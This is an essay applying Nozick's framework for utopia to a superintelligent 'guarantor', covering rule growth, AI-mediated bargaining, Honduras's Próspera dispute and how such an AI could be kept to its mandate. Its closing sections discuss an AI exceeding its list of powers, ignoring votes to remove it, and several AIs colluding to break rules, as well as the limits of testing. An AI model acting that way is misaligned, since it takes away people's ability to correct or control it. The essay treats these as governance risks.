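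Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that it wouldn't be enough to require every new superintelligence to be loyal to a peaceful community. Several powerful AIs could fail to reach a bargain, with catastrophic results, even if each one faithfully served the people it was supposed to serve. For example, two AIs might each commit to fighting unless its own community receives 60 per cent of a disputed sea. Each may have good reasons to be firm, but the two demands can't both be met.

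Torges doesn't think we can safely leave this problem to the AIs. One solution he considers is for developers to build separate systems that are compatible, meaning they won't fight damaging conflicts with each other. The guarantor could therefore allow rivals that met some standard of compatibility. This is less restrictive than a ban, but it requires the guarantor to predict how each rival will behave in disputes. If it can't do that reliably, it may fall back on the ban.

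The rules on made minds, copies and rival AIs all require the guarantor to know what is running on other people's computers. Once it can do that, it can enforce each further rule of this kind with little extra effort, so the number of helpers may grow much more slowly than the number of rules. But this single helper would probably intrude on people's lives more than all of Nozick's rules combined.

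### Could AI make the list shorter?

AI could also make some rules unnecessary. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out a decentralized vision of life with advanced AI. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase. Under the theorem named after him, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on an efficient outcome no matter who starts with the rights.

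Suppose smoke from one village's kilns causes damage worth 30 a year to the village next door, and a filter would cost 20. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the kiln owners will buy the filter. If the owners have a right to make smoke, the neighbours can pay them 25 to install one, and both villages will be better off by 5. But if negotiating costs 12, which is more than the 10 they would gain in total, they may ask the guarantor for a rule about smoke instead. If AI agents can negotiate at a cost of 1, the villages no longer need that rule.

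Cheap AI agents could also remove several of Bader's traps. Ann's agent could find communities she had never heard of and estimate how long they would last. The sixty villagers' agents could arrange a conditional move in an afternoon. If moving becomes cheap enough, the guarantor would not need to subsidize it. In each case, people would handle the problem by contract, much as Nozick thought they could when communities change around their members.

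In a passage that a reader quotes on the Cosmos Institute's site, Krier concedes that agents shift some costs elsewhere, such as to computing and protecting private data. He thinks sceptics underestimate the overall saving, since agents don't get tired. Another objection on the site is that bargaining could become an arms race. If the kiln owners buy a better negotiator, the neighbours will have to buy one too, and both may pay more to divide the same 10.

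Even when transaction costs are low, bargaining needs some kind of enforcement. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which shares much of Krier's hope, says that the parties need justified trust that agreements will be upheld, and that Coase's theorem by itself doesn't address fairness. In the example, the filter gets installed either way, but it matters a great deal to the neighbours whether they get clean air for nothing or pay 25 a year for it, so someone has to decide who starts with which rights.

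So AI could plausibly shorten the parts of the list that exist because it is hard to get information, travel and negotiate. It would do much less to shorten the parts about copying, weapons or rival AIs, which exist because of what people become able to do. It might even make the problem of persuasion worse, since an AI agent with enough information about Ann to find her a home could also use it to talk her out of going.

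### What happens in online communities

Online communities provide some evidence about how rules grow when leaving is easy. In *No Mods, No Masters*, Sobel and Grimmelmann (2025) study projects whose founders wanted to escape bureaucracy, meaning professional administrators who follow set procedures. They argue that communities above a moderate size tend to develop a bureaucracy to moderate posts, and they compare this to the way several unrelated groups of crustaceans evolved crab-like bodies.

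Parler, a social network that became popular with American conservatives in 2020, promised not to censor. Users soon tested the promise, and Parler began removing posts that were pornographic, rude or insulting to Parler. Wikipedia started out fairly anarchic, but scholars now call it a "self-organizing bureaucracy". Facebook's early rule, as one employee recalled it, was to take down anything that made you feel bad in your gut. By 2024 Facebook's parent company reported about 40,000 people working on safety and security, including about 15,000 who reviewed content.

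These cases fit two of the ways lists grow. Facebook spelled out its rules partly because it had hired many moderators from different backgrounds, who couldn't all rely on the same instincts. It also needed more staff to apply the rules. Parler's founders discovered that they wanted to forbid things their original principle allowed.

The growth of rules on Parler and Wikipedia may tell us little about a guarantor, because both are communities, and Nozick allows a community to have as many rules as its members will accept. If people can leave a strict site for a lax one, the rules within each site can grow without adding anything to the common order. This growth might even reduce the guarantor's work, because a community that settles its own quarrels has less reason to call for help.

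But a guarantor that hears complaints from millions of people will face some of the same pressures as Facebook. A single AI could decide every case itself, so it might not need thousands of pages of rules to keep moderators consistent. People would still want to know in advance what it would decide, which is another reason to write rules down.

The evidence is also limited because Sobel and Grimmelmann's paper is an unfinished draft. They chose their examples to illustrate a thesis and didn't compare a random sample of communities, so we can't tell how many large ones have stayed informal. They also accept that governance needn't be bureaucratic. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, for instance, he overrode its specialized teams and made many decisions himself. That reduced the role of procedure, but few people would want a guarantor to govern that way.

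### Three ways to stop

One way to keep the list short is to admit only the rules that voluntary membership requires. This would exclude a rule that every village must have a library, since people can belong willingly to a village without one. It would admit rules against guards who stop people from leaving, and probably rules against making minds that can't want to leave.

The test's result depends on what "voluntary" means. If it means only that nobody is using force, the test allows the persuasive AI and the reloaded copy. If it means that people would stay even with cheap travel, true beliefs and strong wills, the test admits every duty that Bader's argument suggests. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture on the power of online platforms, makes the related point that a decision not to leave gives a ruler authority only if there are reasonable alternatives, so we need some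 view of what good government looks like before we can appeal to people's freedom to go.

The test also excludes some rules that nearly everybody might want. Suppose a hundred communities each value the survival of a rainforest at 1, and saving it costs 10. No community will pay for that alone, but a tax of 0.1 each would save the forest and leave all of them better off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that gains of this kind could matter a great deal for the future. It favours spreading power widely but warns against highly fragmented government, because people need some way to fund shared goals together, such as taxation. A strict test of voluntary membership would give up those gains, though a short list of rules may be worth the loss.

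Another approach is to give the guarantor a narrow mandate. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that the more urgently we need a central body, the less we should ask it to do. For example, if the atomic energy agency also promoted women's rights in Iran, it would lose its credibility there, and Iran would go nuclear without advancing women's rights. The essay adds that people who want a new global agency should be willing to abolish an existing central agency in exchange. A similar rule could let the guarantor take on a new duty only if it gives up an existing one.

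A trade of that sort would make people think harder about what they add. But a sensible list might have nothing on it that we could safely give up. A new weapon might call for a new rule without making the right to leave any less important. Even a mandate with a single purpose can require broad powers. Preventing rival superintelligences, for example, might require the guarantor to watch every large computer in the world. In the essay's own example, the American constitution clearly limited the federal government to certain powers, but Franklin Roosevelt violated that limit during the Great Depression. If that account is right, the limit failed in an emergency, which is when people most want to add rules.

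Rules could also expire after, say, ten years unless the communities voted to renew them. This suits rules about new powers, because people usually write them before they understand the danger. If persuasive AI turned out to be no better than a good preacher at keeping people in a community, the rule against it would lapse without anyone campaigning to repeal it. Expiry also suits Nozick's wish to leave the details of the framework open to improvement.

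But some rules are dangerous to drop even briefly. If the ban on rival superintelligences lapsed for a month, someone might build one that made it impossible to restore the ban. The right to leave shouldn't expire either, since a community could wait until it did and then stop people from leaving. Renewal also depends on who votes. If every copy has a vote, the copies will help decide whether to keep the limit on copying. Expiry therefore seems best for helpers and for rules whose loss we could reverse, with a few others kept permanently.

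Nozick has doubts about listing exceptions in advance and about whether any set of principles is complete, which is a reason not to expect any of these methods to work automatically. But he exempts guidelines that protect people's freedom to choose, so he evidently thinks we can settle some rules beforehand.

A rule for when to stop adding rules is also a principle, so we should expect it to have exceptions too. Someone who has promised to admit only the rules that voluntary membership requires will still want to forbid murder, even where it doesn't affect whether anyone's membership is voluntary. A superintelligence could foresee many more exceptions than Nozick could, and might write a much better list. But foresight couldn't settle a disagreement about whether something *ought* to be an exception, since two people can agree on everything that will happen to the rainforest and still disagree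 about the tax.

Stopping rules can still put the burden of proof on whoever wants to add a rule, and a proposal for compulsory libraries would probably fail under any of them. But somebody has to judge the hard cases, and a guarantor with the power to recognize exceptions can expand its own role without adding to the written list.

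## What would keep the guarantor to its list?

Nozick calls the problem of controlling the central authority "difficult and important", but he leaves it aside because he has "nothing special to add" to the existing literature on federations and on checks and balances. In an endnote he quotes a passage from a volume on federalism edited by the political scientist Arthur MacMahon. According to the passage, no constitution can reliably stop a determined federal government from turning the federation into a centralized state if it may use force against member states that neglect their duties. But if it may not use force, determined member states can ignore it.

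A human guarantor might be strong enough to stop invaders but too weak to rule everyone. Suppose there are ten equally strong communities, and the guarantor is as strong as four of them. It can defeat any three that join together to attack a neighbour, but if it tries to rule all ten, they can join forces and defeat it. This works only while the guarantor's strength stays within those limits and the communities can agree to act together. A superintelligence as strong as a thousand communities would be far better at stopping invaders, but the ten could do nothing to stop it from ruling them.

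### An authority that nobody can leave

In Nozick's framework, a community that treats its members badly will lose them. The guarantor doesn't face this pressure, because its rules apply everywhere. Ann can move to a cheaper village if hers triples its dues, but if the guarantor triples its tax, she'll pay it wherever she lives.

Leaving some territory outside the guarantor's reach would give people somewhere to go. But people there could build weapons or abuse minds they had created, which is why Yudkowsky's Sysop was supposed to reach everywhere. Letting different parts of a country try slightly different frameworks, as Nozick suggests, would help a little, since people could compare them and move. But whoever enforced the rules common to all the parts would still have no competitor.

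Elections, courts and a free press help people control governments they can't easily leave. These work partly because a ruler needs other people's help. A president who wants to ignore a court needs police officers to ignore it too, and some may refuse. A superintelligence that ran its own inspectors and police wouldn't need anyone's help. Its subjects could still vote to remove it, but the vote would take effect only if the superintelligence chose to respect it.

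Nozick says that people's conclusions about how to control a central authority will affect which protective agencies they hire. This is plausible while there are several agencies, because an agency with better safeguards can attract clients from the others. Once one agency dominates, dissatisfied clients have no other agency to switch to.

### How a protective agency becomes a state

Even if people can't control the guarantor, they might have less reason to complain about its power if it gained that power without wronging anyone. Nozick tries to show in Part I that a minimal state could arise this way. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, divides the derivation into three stages. First, private agencies form. Then one agency, or an alliance of them, comes to dominate each area. Finally, the dominant agency extends its protection,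 at a low price if necessary, to outsiders whom it has forbidden to use risky methods against its clients.

The third stage depends on two principles. Suppose Ben, who has no agency, suspects Ann stole his horse. He plans to question a few neighbours and, if they convince him, take a horse from her stable. Under the principle about risk, Ann's agency may stop him if his method is unreliable or if the agency has too little information to tell. Under the principle of compensation, the agency must then compensate him for the disadvantage it has imposed, which it can do by hearing his case itself. Nozick admits he can't state this principle exactly and isn't "completely comfortable" using it.

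Nozick thinks the dominant agency's position is unique because it alone has the power to enforce its own judgement about which methods are acceptable, though it doesn't claim any special right to rule.

Warren argues that we can interpret the derivation in two ways. On the weaker interpretation, Nozick wants to show only that a state *could* arise without wronging anyone, even if some people never consented to it. This would refute anarchists who think that a state without universal consent must violate rights. On the stronger interpretation, he wants to show that a minimal state *would* have arisen if nobody had violated anyone's rights, and that this justifies having one now. Bader, who worked out the stronger version, connects it with how we correct past injustices. Just as we return a stolen car because its owner would still have it if nobody had stolen it, we should have the institutions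 that would exist if nobody had violated any rights.

Warren concludes that the stronger version fails at every stage and the weaker one fails only at the third. At the first stage, people might buy specialized services from different firms instead of complete protection from one agency. At the second, several agencies might coexist indefinitely. Rothbard thought a dominant agency was conceivable but not very likely. Another anarchist, Roy Childs, mocked the idea that an alliance of agencies is a monopoly, since by that reasoning the world's farmers have a monopoly on food.

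The third stage has more serious problems. Rothbard objected that if an agency may use force against people because their activities seem risky, there is almost no limit to what it may do. Warren agrees, and draws the line at the start of an aggressive act. On his view, you may resist a robber breaking into your house but not use force against known robbers meeting for pizza. He also objects that fair compensation requires a price that nobody has agreed to. Childs complained that the compensation for losing your independence is the state itself. And if outsiders can get protection at a reduced rate, some paying clients may leave to get it too.

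Warren's case against the third stage assumes that rights are nearly absolute, so people may normally cross one another's boundaries only with consent. He says so openly, and most of the anarchists Nozick was answering shared this assumption, but many other people don't. The pizza example also helps him because eating pizza is harmless. A group growing a lethal virus in a kitchen hasn't attacked anyone either, yet few people would want to wait until it did. Warren considers an exception for imminent catastrophes, which might cover this group but might not cover a laboratory whose virus would be ready in five years.

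Even so, Rothbard's worry seems right in one respect, because the agency itself estimates the risks, so the limits on its power depend on its own judgement. This would matter less if people could switch to another agency, but by the third stage they can't.

Warren sees a similar loosening of limits in Nozick's later views. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier libertarianism "seriously inadequate" and accepted taxes for programmes that express a society's shared concerns. Warren thinks Nozick's exceptions to rights were always likely to lead there. This is speculative as an explanation of why Nozick changed his mind, since the reason he gave was that his theory had neglected the symbolic importance of politics. But it's a fair warning that someone who permits exceptions for a minimal state may find it hard to refuse them for a larger one.

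### Could a superintelligence gain its position without wronging anyone?

The second stage may be easier for a superintelligence than for a human agency. Rothbard's doubts make most sense if the agencies are about equally strong. If one agency settled nearly every dispute well, charged less than the others and never lost a fight, most people would want to join it. A superintelligence might therefore become dominant just by selling a good service. It could probably afford to compensate outsiders too.

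The principle about risk is harder to apply. Suppose human courts convict three innocent people in every hundred trials, while the superintelligence convicts one in ten thousand. By its standards every human court is unreliable, so it could forbid them all from trying its clients. If nearly everybody were a client, communities could no longer judge their own members. Clients could prevent this by agreeing to accept the village court despite its mistakes, and a guarantor that respected Nozick's framework would have to allow it. But then whether the village had a court would depend on the consent of each member, including those born there.

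The principle also applies to whoever builds the superintelligence. Suppose the project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which is eight million deaths on average. An agency that may stop Ben from taking a horse on weak evidence could surely stop this project too. The principle would apply even if nobody knew the real probability, because Nozick extends it to methods about which people have too little information. So if the builders went ahead without everyone's agreement and succeeded, the guarantor would still owe its position to a risk that others were entitled to prevent.

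Universal consent would avoid this difficulty. Warren accepts that a state would be justified if every adult in its territory gave clear-headed and informed consent to what it did. But it's hard to imagine eight billion people all consenting, and if a superintelligence had persuaded them, we might doubt that they were clear-headed. Children born later would also live under a guarantor they had never chosen.

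A superintelligence could therefore gain its position permissibly in principle, but the likely routes to power all seem to wrong somebody. Even if it gained power permissibly, we would know little about how it would behave afterwards, since a fairly elected president can become a dictator. The people living under a guarantor have at least as much reason to care about what it does next, and who can change its instructions, as about how it gained power.

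### Who may change the list?

Nozick wants the framework to be "fixed as voluntary" and its details to stay open to improvement. He doesn't say who should make the improvements. The list could be permanent, the communities could amend it, or the guarantor could interpret it as new cases arise.

If the list is permanent, any mistake in it will be permanent too. Suppose the list forbids communities from using guards or locked gates to keep people in, and one community later implants a device in its members that makes them ill whenever they cross the boundary. The device obviously traps them, but a guarantor that follows the exact words of the list can't stop it. Worse, the guarantor might have to protect that community from neighbours who tried to rescue the members.

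If the communities could amend the list, they could close this gap, but they would need a voting rule. With a two-thirds majority, 67 communities out of 100 could make the other 33 pay for the army. Requiring unanimity would prevent this but make useful changes difficult. If each of the 100 communities independently had a 98 per cent chance of supporting a sensible amendment, the amendment would pass only about 13 per cent of the time. A community that traps its members could also veto any amendment aimed at it.

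Requiring unanimity doesn't protect even the right to leave if leaders vote on behalf of their communities, because that right protects members from their leaders, and every leader might want to abolish it. So the members would have to vote themselves. They still might not all get what they want, since their wishes about the common order conflict and nobody can leave it for another.

The number of communities isn't fixed either. If each community has one vote, a community of a thousand people could split into ten groups of a hundred and get ten votes. The guarantor could count people instead, but then small communities would have little protection against large ones.

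A guarantor that interprets the list could deal with the implants immediately, because it would understand that the rule was meant to let people leave. But it could also extend other rules in ways nobody intended. It might decide, for example, that persuasive missionaries are a kind of invasion and ban them. Communities that disagreed would have to appeal to the guarantor, which would then judge the limits of its own power.

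We could combine these arrangements by making the right to leave permanent, letting people vote on the details and giving a separate court the power to interpret both. But suppose a majority votes that anyone who wants to leave must give five years' notice. The court would have to decide whether this is a detail or a violation of the right itself, and its decision would matter only if the guarantor obeyed it. Honduras's constitution has some clauses that nobody may amend, and the country's dispute over special zones shows how hard it can be to keep such an arrangement stable.

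### Próspera and the Honduran state

In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed that developing countries let new institutions govern thinly populated areas, to encourage growth. Honduras tried a version of this idea, and PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese* describes what followed. Opponents filed more than fifty constitutional challenges, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against the scheme. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges. In January 2013 it amended the constitution to permit a similar kind of zone, called a ZEDE, with its own taxes, courts and police. PeaceLink, an activist site, regards the judges' removal as a kind of coup. Even on a kinder view, Congress made way for the zones by removing judges who had stood in its way.

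The best-known zone is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. According to la diaria's *Próspera*, it started with about $120 million, partly from Silicon Valley investors such as Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. Companies there could operate under rules very different from those in the rest of the country. In some respects it resembled a community in Nozick's framework, except that its freedom was a special grant from one state. In 2020 the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock protested that nobody had properly consulted its people.

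Xiomara Castro then won the presidency after promising to abolish the zones, which she thought weakened the state's authority over its own territory. In 2022 Congress repealed the law that allowed them. Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2024 a majority of the Supreme Court's judges struck down both that law and the 2013 amendment, because they affected parts of the constitution that nobody may amend.

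The ruling also applied retroactively, as if the zones' legal basis had never existed. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* describes the dispute over whether it could. Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, says that the original law promised a transition of at least ten years and that treaties protect existing investments for at least fifty years. The company also cites an article of the constitution against retroactive laws. The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos replies that this article covers penalties such as prison and fines, and that the court may make constitutional rulings retroactive. He adds that the investors still have the same property rights as everyone else, since nobody has expropriated them.

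Investors thought they had a fifty-year promise, but it lasted about ten. That is a good reason for a community to be wary of a guarantor that can change its terms. The Hondurans who voted for Castro also have a reasonable argument, because it isn't obvious why one Congress, having removed the judges who objected, should be able to bind the country for half a century. If we want a guarantor's promises to be unbreakable, we need to be confident that the right people made them, because later generations won't be able to correct any mistakes.

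Próspera has had some help from outside Honduras, having taken its case to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. It first claimed about $10.7 billion, then reduced this to about $1.6 billion, according to La Prensa's *El costo de la incertidumbre*. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, partly because of cases like this one. A new government reversed that decision, and the renewed membership took effect on 16 August 2026, according to Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026). Honduras is still contesting the claim, though it now employs one law firm for the case instead of two, according to La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026* (2026).

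The tribunal hasn't settled who governs Próspera. By Brimen's count, about 600 companies had registered there at the peak, and firms still operate there without the legal regime that attracted them. On 15 September 2026 a Próspera official swore in a "civil prosecutor", whose duties include enforcing the zone's rules and collecting its taxes. Six days later the Honduran attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint accusing both men of treason and usurping public functions. The office says no private body may take on public authority in Honduras, according to El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera*.

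The company says it isn't a party to that complaint. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company proposed talks the next day. The first task would be to establish which rules now apply to its investment. The two sides still disagree about that four years after the repeal.

There might be less confusion under a global guarantor than there has been in Honduras, because everyone would know whose interpretation would prevail. But a community that lost its charter couldn't appeal to a tribunal outside the guarantor's control or hope for a later government. Honduras returned to ICSID because its voters chose a new president and because it wants foreign investment, while a superintelligence might not need votes or investment.

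### Would the guarantor limit itself?

If nobody can force the guarantor to keep to its list, people have to rely on its disposition to do so. A more capable AI may understand its limits better, but that doesn't mean it will respect them. Suppose the guarantor has to prevent invasions, and its list forbids it to read private letters. If the letters would reveal planned attacks, a very capable guarantor would quickly see this. It would leave them unread only if its designers had made it put the ban before the task.

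Designers might try to make the guarantor safer by dividing its power among three AIs and requiring at least two to agree before it acts. If each AI had an independent 1 per cent chance of being inclined to exceed the list, the chance that at least two would be so inclined would be about 0.03 per cent. But if their shared training gave that inclination to either all three or none, the chance would still be 1 per cent. The designers would also need to show that the AIs wouldn't cooperate to break the rules.

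Testing can provide only limited reassurance. Suppose a proposed guarantor never exceeds its list in 3,000 realistic tests. It could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If it then decided a million cases a day, it might exceed the list a thousand times daily. The tests would also have to take place while people could still switch it off, so they couldn't show directly how it would behave once nobody could.

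Developers can withdraw a faulty AI system as long as they still control it. The communities could try to keep the same advantage by giving the guarantor its powers gradually, starting with a few rules in a few places, and by keeping enough combined power to overrule it. They would then be in the position of the ten communities that can defeat their guarantor if they unite. They could stay in that position only if no attacker was too strong for such a guarantor to stop, so their safety depends partly on whether they can prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence.
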